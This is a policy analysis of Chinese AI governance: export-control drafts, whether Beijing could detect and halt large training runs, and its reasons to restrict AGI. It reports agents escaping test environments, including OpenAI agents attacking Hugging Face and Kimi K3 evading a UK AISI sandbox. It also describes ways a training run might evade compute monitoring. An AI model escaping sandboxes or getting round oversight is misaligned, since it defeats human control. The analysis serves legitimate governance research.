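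The ministries may also narrow the rules. *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024) found that the 2023 revision cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134. The ministries had narrowed or clarified several of the draft's entries on frontier technologies in response to industry comments. AI companies therefore have a realistic chance of changing the present draft, particularly its vague ranking test.

### Do these measures limit what companies can build?

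None of them does so directly. The draft's thresholds apply only when the core technology leaves the country, so a company could train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP in China, a hundred times the threshold, and sell access to it worldwide through an API. Even the entry on AI that writes malicious code prohibits exporting such AI but not developing it.

Beijing's response to Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, follows the same pattern. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters article, says that models like Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. Officials who fear such a model may want one of their own while keeping it away from foreigners and criminals.

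The measures can slow development indirectly. Chip guidance can delay a company by months, as it did DeepSeek, and travel limits can cut researchers off from foreign colleagues. The Straits Times predicts that the export rules will also hamper development, because developers are training ever larger models. The export rules' effect would probably be small while API sales are exempt and open-source releases get automatic licences. It would grow if officials began to delay those licences.

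The draft could also make a future limit on training easier to write. The ministries have now defined an advanced model in numbers, and they will learn from registration who owns such models and where the technology goes. But they issue the catalogue under the Foreign Trade Law, which governs trade with other countries. Officials would need a different legal basis to stop a company from training a large model for domestic use.

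### How did Washington's order on Anthropic's models differ?

In June 2026, before China published its draft, the US Commerce Department barred foreign entities from using two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin of 22 June. The department had revoked the order by 6 July, according to that day's bulletin.

The American order went further than the Chinese draft in one respect, by stopping foreigners from using the models at all. This is partly because the companies distribute their models differently. Anthropic keeps its weights private, so an export rule that exempted API access would have barely affected its foreign business. Most Chinese developers publish their weights, so blocking their APIs would achieve little once foreigners had downloaded the models.

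Washington imposed and withdrew its order within weeks, while Beijing consulted companies in July, published a draft in October and still had no final rule in December. This slow process was specific to the catalogue, and Chinese officials acted much faster on chips, where they could tell a few large companies what not to buy.

The American order came about a month before reports of Beijing's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. It may have encouraged Chinese officials to consider restrictions of their own, but their worries about foreign takeovers went back at least to Manus. In both countries, the restrictions concerned foreigners' access to models and left developers free to train more capable ones at home.

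## Could Beijing find and stop a large training run?

Beijing could probably find a very large training run inside China and stop it within days. Such a run needs tens of thousands of scarce chips and tens of megawatts of electricity, and only about ten Chinese companies could attempt one. Smaller runs, training abroad and military projects would be harder to stop. Maintaining a halt for years would also be hard, because better methods keep reducing the compute a strong model needs.

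### What does a halt require?

To halt development, officials would need:

- a definition of the forbidden activity
- knowledge of who is doing it and where
- a point at which they can intervene, such as the delivery of chips or the supply of power
- enforcers who are still willing to act years later.

Chinese rules don't yet contain such a definition. Release licensing covers public services, and the thresholds in Announcement No. 48 cover exports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes one for a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site.

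Beijing could adopt similar limits without a treaty, but they would be severe. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, since models could otherwise keep improving without larger runs. Officials would find this research much harder to police than large runs, because a researcher can test many ideas on a small model.

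Officials would have about three months to notice and stop a run that lasts 100 days. Developers save checkpoints as they go, so officials would also have to secure those to prevent the company from resuming the run later. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

### How many chips and how much power does a run need?

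A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days and draw about 40 MW. This assumes chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of an H100, running at 40% of that peak. Each chip then performs 4×10¹⁴ operations per second, so the run takes 2.5×10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. The power estimate assumes roughly 1.4 kW per chip, including cooling and other overheads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kW per chip.

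The same run would be larger on Chinese chips. The Ascend 950 is Huawei's flagship AI chip for 2026, according to Epoch AI. Huawei rates a server with eight of the 950DT version at 3.4 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 0.43 petaflops per chip. A cabinet of 64 has a 100 kW power supply, so each chip can draw at most about 1.6 kW, not counting building cooling.

| Training run | Chip | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
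|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | H100 or similar | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Ascend 950DT | 68,000 | Up to 106 MW |
| 2×10²⁵ FLOP, the largest known Chinese runs | H100 or similar | 5,800 | 8 MW |
| 2×10²⁵ FLOP | Ascend 950DT | 13,600 | Up to 21 MW |
| 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP, the estimate for Kimi K2.5 | H100 or similar | 1,700 | 2.3 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' proposal | H100 or similar | 290 | 0.4 MW |

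The Huawei figures depend heavily on the type of arithmetic used. Huawei rates the 950DT as more than twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer that could do nearly all its training in that format would need about 31,500 chips for the larger run.

DeepSeek has reportedly been allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s. If they are the 950DT version, they could complete a training run in 100 days that is slightly larger than any known Chinese one, but they would need 14 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. To reach that sooner, DeepSeek would have to obtain many more chips, and Huawei or customs officers would probably know about it.

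### What would power, chip and cloud records reveal?

Most research on enforcing AI limits considers how one country could check on another. One such study, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), reports that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. Foreign satellites would therefore probably find the 40 MW site in the example and might miss the 8 MW one. Beijing has an easier task at home, since it can question the companies, read their accounts and send inspectors.

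**Power.** State-owned companies run China's grid, and a new 40 MW customer needs a connection before it can operate. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at about 500 worldwide. There are many more now, but the number in China would still be manageable for inspectors.

It is harder to tell what a data centre is doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), including chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad. The 10²⁶ FLOP run would take up about 1% of that. The rest could be running chatbots, sorting videos or training smaller models.

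The pattern of a data centre's power use could help Beijing find a large training run. In ordinary training, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes that a meter outside the operator's control can detect this kind of training and that hiding it is expensive. The paper tests the method on a model of a data centre, so the method may work less well in a real one. The grid companies would probably also need faster meters than those they use for billing.

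**Chips.** Huawei knows who bought its Ascend chips, and customs officers know which companies imported Nvidia's legally. These records don't include smuggled chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, although Washington bars their sale to China. But buyers often find such chips through vendors and brokers inside China. Epoch AI used reports on that market to estimate how many chips are smuggled in, and Chinese police could learn far more by questioning the sellers.

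**Cloud services.** Renting chips leaves a contract and a bill. If the renter used a computing voucher, the city that issued it also has a record. But Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu can train on their own clouds, so they would hold the evidence themselves if they were investigated. Their internal figures may also be incomplete. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that developers don't necessarily track the exact compute they use, so officials would have to require companies to measure it before they could enforce a FLOP limit precisely.

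### Why do compute thresholds weaken over time?

A compute threshold is only useful while it roughly tracks what models can do. A ban on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would have stopped Grok 4 but allowed the slightly stronger Kimi K2.5. To hold capabilities at the same level, Beijing would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved, and each reduction would cover more companies and smaller facilities.

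Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into controlling known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings. The other two tasks should remain feasible for longer, because inspectors can shut down a known site completely and only a few factories can make advanced chips. They leave out legal and political obstacles, which could make a halt fail much earlier.

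Published weights would weaken a halt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. For one of the largest Chinese models, 1% is 2×10²³ FLOP, which fewer than 60 H100s could perform in 100 days. Many universities and companies have that many chips. Fine-tuning usually improves a model at particular tasks without turning it into a frontier model, so a halt would still have some effect.

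Reinforcement learning, which now takes up a growing share of developers' compute, is difficult to regulate for other reasons. During this training, the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which may be hard to distinguish from serving customers when compute use is metered from outside. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, reinforcement learning needs fewer updates between chips than ordinary training, so developers can spread the work across several sites more easily. A small amount of it can also improve a model greatly, so the FLOP used can be a poor measure of the capability gained.

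Developers can also get better results from a finished model by giving it more compute during inference, when someone uses it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that heavy inference could make a model trained below the limit as powerful as one trained above it, although many current techniques stop helping after a point. It suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference.

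*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed current compute thresholds and found that all apply to training, not inference. Beijing would be reluctant to limit inference, because hospitals and factories use it whenever they use AI, and government policy is to increase that use.

Beijing could avoid some of these problems by regulating companies by name. It could tell the ten or so leading developers to stop training more capable models, and judge their models by test results regardless of how much compute they used. This would suit the informal way officials already deal with large companies. The approach would stop working if better methods allowed hundreds of organisations to train such models.

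### Could Beijing stop training abroad?

Chinese companies do some of their largest training runs abroad, where Beijing controls neither the power supply nor the data centres. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026) calls the arrangement 外训内推, or training abroad and running the finished models at home. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 24% of China's compute would be in foreign data centres by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). Three-quarters of those data centres are in Southeast Asia. The institute warned that this compute is hard to measure because neither the cloud companies nor their Chinese customers disclose much.

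One overseas cloud contract can provide enough compute for a frontier training run. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Nvidia rates each chip at about 2.25×10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, Tencent could complete a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days without using any chips in China.

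Even a start-up can rent a significant amount of computing power. INF Tech, based in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If those chips are as fast as B200s, they could perform about 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, nearly as much as the largest known Chinese training runs. Tan cites the view that this is orders of magnitude too few chips to train a frontier model, which is reasonable if the comparison is with the largest American models.

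Beijing can't switch off a data centre in Malaysia, but it can order Alibaba's managers in Hangzhou to stop using it. Most of the engineers who would run the training live in China. Capital controls also require Chinese banks to check large payments abroad, though a company with foreign income could pay from an overseas account. Officials would therefore have a good chance of stopping a large company that wanted to stay in China, but less influence over a small team that had moved abroad with its money and staff.

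The American government may be able to stop some of this training more directly. Tan says Washington could add conditions on remote use to its chip export licences, but has not historically done so. The Remote Access Security Act would give it wider authority over cloud access. According to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), the House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January, and it was still pending in the Senate in mid-November. By then, Chinese companies were trying to reserve foreign capacity in case the rules changed.

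Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says Moonshot wanted at least 8,000 chips in European data centres, mainly for inference, and also asked about training. An American official had earlier accused the company of training on a cluster in Thailand. If Washington closed off foreign data centres, Chinese companies would have to do more of their training in China, where Beijing could stop it.

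### Would local governments and ministries enforce a halt?

Local governments would do much of the inspecting, but many compete to attract AI companies and data centres. According to American Affairs, Shanghai's vouchers cover up to 80% of training fees, while Hangzhou pays companies 1 million yuan for making a model open source. A halt would require these cities to stop work they had been paying for.

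A ban on large training runs would hurt some places more than others. Guizhou might lose little, because it could rent its data centres to customers who only wanted to run existing models. Hangzhou would have much more reason to protect its companies, which include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Control of the grid also varies. In western Inner Mongolia, which hosts one of the national computing hubs, the regional government wants the data centres' business and also owns the power company that would be ordered to cut them off.

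Local officials can undermine a central policy, as some have done with pollution control. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an blocked air quality monitors with cotton to lower the readings, and a court later jailed them. Beijing has sent its own inspection teams to the provinces so it doesn't have to rely on local reports. It could do the same for AI, and it could judge local leaders partly on enforcement, as it did when it banned cryptocurrency mining. The teams would need enough technical knowledge to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary computing.

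Ministries also have conflicting interests. The NDRC leads Eastern Data, Western Computing, a programme begun in 2022 to build eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres, mostly where power is cheap. MIIT promotes industries that a halt would hurt. No agency is specifically responsible for training, and each would want to exempt some projects. A senior Party leader would probably have to take charge to get them to share information and follow one rule.

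Chinese regulators aren't independent of the Party, which would make a halt easier to start but less reliable. A company could not delay an order from the Party leadership for years by challenging it in court. But if the leadership wanted an exception for a favoured company or lost interest after a year, no regulator could insist on the original rule.

### Who could stop the state's own work?

The answer differs for private companies, state laboratories and the armed forces.

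Private companies are the easiest to stop. Officials know who the main developers are, most of their leaders live in China, and a large run involves too many engineers and suppliers to keep secret for long. If Xi wanted DeepSeek or Moonshot to stop a run in China, summoning the founder would probably be enough. An order covering the whole industry would require more inspection, because each company would worry that its rivals were cheating.

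State laboratories depend on the government for money, buildings and senior appointments, so the ministry or city behind a laboratory could end a project by cutting its budget, but it may want the project to succeed. State bodies don't always follow central policy, as the hidden mining machines in public institutions showed. Tan reports that at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities have sought access to restricted American technology through foreign cloud services.

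A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would also miss the training that state laboratories do. The extra training that turned Intern-S1 into Intern-S1-Pro took about 8×10²³ FLOP, which about 230 H100s could complete in 100 days. Even Scher and colleagues' much lower limit would catch this training only if officials also counted the compute Alibaba used to train the original Qwen model.

Military projects would be the hardest to check. Civilian regulators such as the CAC have no real authority over the People's Liberation Army, and secrecy rules would keep most officials from learning what the army was training. The army answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. He could order a halt, but he would depend on officers to tell him whether they had obeyed. The army would still need chips and electricity for a very large run, so he could compare the officers' reports with those of Huawei and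 the grid companies.

No court, legislature or independent regulator could force the Party's leaders to stop a project they wanted. The Party's discipline inspectors can punish officials who disobey the leadership, but they can't overrule it. A halt on the state's own work would therefore last only as long as the top leaders supported it. Foreign governments would have particular trouble confirming such a halt, since they can't question Chinese officials or read their records.

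### What could Washington do under American law?

Washington can quickly cut off access to an American model, but it has less power over training. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement without public consultation. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

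The order did not directly restrict training, but it covered the company's foreign employees and could have disrupted their work. Its legal basis was also open to challenge. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export, and according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on an exception for widely available software. Export law would be even less suited to stopping a purely domestic run. Tan notes that selling chips to an American company for use in the United States is not an export.

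The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president broad power to direct private industry for national defence, might go further. The Biden administration used it to make AI companies report on their training, according to Lawfare, in an order that the government has since rescinded. Requiring a report is much milder than stopping a run, and Lawfare considers the law an awkward fit for disputes over AI safety. The Trump administration's own plan, set out in an executive order ten days before the Anthropic letter, was for companies to share advanced models with the government voluntarily before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

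A Chinese founder who received an order from the Party leadership to halt training would have no realistic way to challenge it. An American company could ask a judge to suspend such an order if Congress had not passed a law that clearly allowed it. Anthropic was already in court over an earlier Pentagon decision to blacklist the company.

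## What reasons does Beijing have to restrict AGI?

People in and around the Chinese government worry publicly that enemies could use AI against the Party, that AI could escape human control, that it makes hacking easier, and that it could put millions out of work. Most of what they have published is about how people use AI and which country leads in it. Of the four worries, only loss of control gives Beijing a clear reason to halt the training of more capable models, and Beijing is not known to have officially drawn that conclusion.

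### Which statements carry the most weight?

Xi Jinping's speeches matter most because other officials have to fit their plans around them. When Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote about AI in September 2026, he began with Xi's statements and listed eight points to study in them, according to Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). But Xi speaks in general terms, so officials who want different things can quote the same speech.

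Binding rules, such as the generative AI measures, are better evidence of what the government will make companies do than safety frameworks or ministers' essays are. The CAC's safety frameworks show what regulators are worried about but carry no penalties of their own. A minister's signed essay shows how one ministry sees a problem, and Chen was likely to stress foreign spies because he runs an intelligence agency.

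*Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theory journal, publishes Xi's speeches, but it also publishes academics, and its website reposts articles from elsewhere, so appearing there doesn't make an article Party doctrine. For example, the website reposted *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, by the law professor Zou Xuegeng (2026), from the newspaper *Guangming Daily*. Zou fairly describes the revised Cybersecurity Law as neither treating AI as a danger to wall off nor exempting it from supervision.

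State newspapers that write partly for foreigners are weaker evidence of the leadership's plans. In November 2026 a *New York Times* column predicted that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* dismissed the column as fiction. The newspaper would probably have done so whatever those plans were.

Academics and retired officials can say more than serving officials, but outsiders rarely know whether anyone in power listens to them. Outsiders also can't see Politburo discussions, advisers' confidential reports or classified research on AI. Censors remove some criticism before it appears. The lack of a public case for a halt is therefore weaker evidence in China than it would be in the United States.

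### What did the security minister warn about?

Chen's essay appeared on 13 September 2026 in the CAC's magazine, *China Cyberspace*. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) calls it one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI. The first two columns of the table below follow the summaries in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026) and HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. The third column is an inference about where each risk would lead.

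| Risk | Chen's main examples | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written rumours and automated accounts | Restrict content and bots |
| Cyberattacks | New American models that speed up the search for software flaws | Restrict hacking tools, and build Chinese ones |
| Espionage and leaks | Chinese users who put sensitive data into foreign AI products | Restrict foreign products and data exports |
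| Technological monopoly | Foreign blacklists, technology controls and closed models | Develop Chinese AI faster |
| Social governance | Laws and ethical rules that lag behind the technology | Write new laws |
| Warfare | AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Develop military AI |

Two of Chen's six risks are reasons to speed up development. He complains that monopoly leaves China with too little access to advanced technology, and he says that in warfare the side with better algorithms will hold the initiative. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that he didn't mention human extinction.

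Chen's proposals are mostly about supervision. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and more research into chips and software. Chen also wanted faster progress on laws covering AI "research, development, application and oversight". Covering research and development would extend the present rules, which mostly exempt research on models that the public can't use. A law on research could apply to the training of a frontier model, but China Daily's summary of his essay gives no details, and in the same essay Chen called AI a strategic industry and innovation its primary driving force.

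### Does AI threaten the Party's rule?

Chen put political security first. He wrote that "hostile forces" were using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and on a large scale. In Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*, a Romanian summary of a *New York Times* article, Kyle Chan of Brookings said that a fake video of Xi announcing something he had never said could cause chaos if people believed it.

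This fear leads to limits on use, such as labels on AI-generated content, checks on chatbots and action against automated accounts. Halting frontier training would do little to address it, because open-weight models that can write convincing rumours are already on computers around the world, and a foreign agency would not have to obey a Chinese halt.

Fear of leaks leads Beijing to limit foreign products. In July 2026 the industry ministry said it had found security risks in some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Dima 2026, *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI*). Chinese companies can also leak information. Dima reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot of passing its users' requests to Claude, including Chinese military surveillance images and confidential material from Chinese technology companies. If the accusation is true, officials have a reason to inspect Moonshot's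 systems more closely, but they could do that without limiting how capable its models are.

Some security officials want to use more AI. In November 2026, Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to the intelligence services, wrote a front-page article in *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper. Hoje Macau's *Responsável defende uso de IA para conter riscos* (2026) reports that he proposed a national network that would use AI to detect threats in technology, finance and biology as they arose. Fu said that institutions were not keeping up with technology, and he called for faster legislation and stronger central leadership by the Party. The network he proposed would itself need capable Chinese models.

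### Could an AI company rival the Party?

A company with AGI could gain powers that only states have now. It could run research, hacking and persuasion campaigns with a few thousand staff, and ministries that relied on its models would struggle to punish it. The Party has before curbed the power of founders such as Jack Ma, whose company, Ant, had nothing as useful as AGI.

There is little direct evidence that Chinese leaders think this way about AI developers. Chen blamed hostile forces, foreign spies, foreign governments and outdated laws. According to Lianhe Zaobao's report, none of his six risks was a Chinese company growing too strong. He might have left this out because a minister would be unlikely to call DeepSeek a threat to the Party in a public magazine.

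If leaders do have this worry, they would want closer state ownership, so that the technology existed but belonged to someone they controlled. They could demand board seats, put state engineers inside the laboratory or insist that security agencies get new models first. Full nationalisation would give them the most control, but they would risk losing the researchers. A halt would also remove the rival, but the Party would lose a technology that it wants for itself and that American companies would keep developing.

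### What have regulators said about loss of control?

Chinese regulators have described loss of control more starkly each year. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes the first two versions of the CAC's AI Safety Governance Framework. In September 2024 the drafters wrote that they couldn't rule out a future AI that obtained resources by itself, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. In September 2025 they added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

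The third version, of 14 September 2026, focuses more on the present. It describes AI as increasingly able to act in the physical world and to deceive people, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) also reports a warning that AI has shown a self-accelerating trend that could take it beyond human control. This trend resembles the recursive self-improvement that DeepSeek and Z.ai hope for, so regulators who wanted to act on the warning would have to start with research at such companies.

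So far they have asked for something milder. In her column *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* (2026), Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, describes a CAC-linked report from the same month on frontier risks. The risks it covers range from attacks on power and transport systems to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. The report recommends evaluating systems before deployment and monitoring them afterwards, which developers could do while still training ever larger models.

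China's May 2026 policy on AI agents lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the policy, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour, and users should keep the power to make final decisions. The government has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI told CNA would be the world's first. The planned standard is the best evidence that China's statements about loss of control aren't meant only for foreign audiences, because it would cost Chinese companies money.

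### What did Xi say?

In a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to the Straits Times' version of *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI, which Mint interprets as a criticism of American chip controls.

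Two days later, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* ("Let AI, the thousand-li horse, run both fast and steadily", 2026), explained that running steadily meant avoiding dangers such as biased algorithms, information bubbles, misuse of data and a wider gap between rich and poor countries. It said that safety requirements should apply to every stage, including model training, but that stability without speed was stagnation. Officials could cite Xi's words about human control to justify limiting training, or the call for AI to run fast to justify building more data centres.

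The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents came to light that same month and gave Party writers a real example. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, an article for *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan (2026) compared the agents to a student who breaks out of the exam hall to search the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong took the danger seriously, citing the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that humans lose control of AI completely, but insisted that refusing to develop or use AI was by no means the answer. Zhong called for clear limits on what agents may decide and for caution at the leading companies, and blamed the incident partly on America's market-led approach.

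On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that escaped test environments and attacked real systems, CNA reports.

### What does the *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion" show?

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published a stronger warning. The article said that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The English phrase usually means AI that improves itself faster and faster, but some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, as a burst of progress.

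Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The commentary on the CAC's website had already mentioned the threat to survival, but many more officials study *Qiushi* than read technical commentaries, and they will take publication there as a sign that the subject is respectable.

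However, the article may give only the journal's own view. It announces no policy, and jacquesthibs notes that it doesn't call for slowing down. Party journals also disagree with one another. In June, *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, published Yang Jianlei's essay *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), which describes AI as a tool with no will of its own. Yang warns that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement. A reader who saw only this essay would conclude that the Party thought loss of control was a myth.

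Sheehan's reading and the objection can both be true. The article is good evidence that officials can now discuss extinction openly, but weak evidence that they plan to do anything about it. A speech by Xi himself using the phrase, or a rule on self-improving systems, would be much better evidence of a change in policy.

### Why hasn't this fear led to a halt?

A halt would make most sense if leaders believed that nobody could control a sufficiently capable system. Limits on public use would then come too late, because a model can escape while its developer is still testing it, as an OpenAI model did. State ownership wouldn't help either, since government engineers would have the same trouble controlling the system.

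CNA reports that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable, and expect standards, security assessments and state supervision to contain its dangers.

Many people in the industry also think the danger is still far off for China. Mint reports that some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories see an existential threat as distant because their models trail American ones. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, seemed to treat American warnings as a reason to catch up. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to reach the level at which they could "also feel the risks", according to a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times.

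This argument gets weaker as Chinese models improve. In August 2026, Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment made by the UK's AI Security Institute. It did no known damage. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang, says that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Both make it harder to treat escaping agents as an American problem.

A serious accident inside China would probably matter more than another article. Sacks finds that Chinese rules often follow incidents, when the Party has to show that it is responding to the public. If a Chinese AI agent shut down a hospital network, officials might suspend similar systems within days, much as they slowed approvals for automated driving after the Xiaomi crash. They would probably first stop people from using the agent. They would stop training too only if they believed that the capability itself was to blame.

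### Does Mythos argue for restriction or for a Chinese version?

The US AI model Mythos alarmed Chinese officials because it can find flaws in software that runs banks, power stations and government networks. According to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyberattacks. He predicted that attack and defence would become fully automatic, with AI fighting AI. Martin notes that Chen didn't accuse anyone of having used either model against China.

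A defender has to find the flaws in a network before an attacker does. If the attacker has Mythos and the defender has a weaker model, the attacker will find some of them first. Kyle Chan, whom Dima quotes from *The Guardian*, sees Chen's warning as part of a wider view that Beijing must move faster to use AI to find its own weak points. Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models in the British and American hacking tests, and a halt in China would keep it from closing that gap.

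The same hacking skills are dangerous inside China. If a Chinese company published the weights of a model as good as Mythos, a criminal in Shenzhen could use it against a Chinese bank, and the company could not cut him off. As Chinese models get better at hacking, Beijing will have more reason to keep the best ones closed, which would be a real change for companies such as Moonshot that publish their weights.

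Developers can reasonably object that a blanket ban on publishing open-weight models would also deprive defenders of useful tools. After the July attack, Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to work out what OpenAI's agents had done, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the job.

Cyber risk gives Beijing a reason to restrict a model's release and tighten state control over it. Officials could let a company train the model, then give access to security agencies and operators of important networks, while the public gets a version that refuses to write cyberattacks. The state might also insist on holding a copy of the weights or having its own staff at the company.

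### What about jobs?

AGI would threaten employment more than any earlier technology. Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026) quotes DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli as saying at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI could eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years and shake society to its foundations. He wanted AI companies to warn the public which occupations would disappear first.

Zhou Tianyong, an economist who was deputy director of the Central Party School's research office until 2010, worries that AI could reduce demand. In an essay of September 2026, translated by Farquharson, he argues that steam and electricity let factories make far more goods, while AI mainly lets companies spend less on workers, buildings and equipment. Because that spending is other people's income, he thinks AI will support growth only if it creates more new income than it destroys in wages, rents and returns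 on capital.

For example, a company might replace workers who earn 10 million yuan a year with software that costs 3 million, leaving its owners the other 7 million. The workers spent four-fifths of their pay, or 8 million. If the owners and the software supplier spend only two-fifths of what they receive, spending falls to 4 million, even though the company produces as much as before.

Competition could soften this by forcing the company to cut its prices, which would leave its customers with more to spend elsewhere. But Zhou expects the owners of the technology to keep most of the gains. He also doubts that the state could redistribute them soon, because its budget already has to cover debt repayments, pensions and healthcare, and reforms to income distribution could take decades.

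Yet Zhou doesn't propose to restrict AI. He wants the government to loosen its controls on the economy, for example by giving farmers land rights they can sell or borrow against, so that people have other ways to earn. He has long advocated market reform, and he now uses AI as a new argument for it. Others could draw the opposite lesson from his analysis and want the state to own a share of the AI companies, so that it could spend some of the profits on people who lost their jobs.

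When officials and judges have responded to job losses, they have done so case by case. Sacks writes that taxi drivers in Wuhan protested after Baidu put driverless taxis on the city's roads, and that this caught the leadership's attention. Chinese courts have ruled for workers who sued after losing their jobs to AI. Such rulings make it more expensive to replace staff, but they don't restrict which models developers may train.

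A stricter policy would be awkward for the government, because job losses come from the AI adoption it is promoting through AI Plus. Slowing adoption in some occupations would protect more jobs in the short run than halting frontier research. If DeepSeek built AGI and used it only to design the next model, for example, few people outside the company would lose their jobs at first.

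## Would Beijing slow down alone, or only together with the United States?

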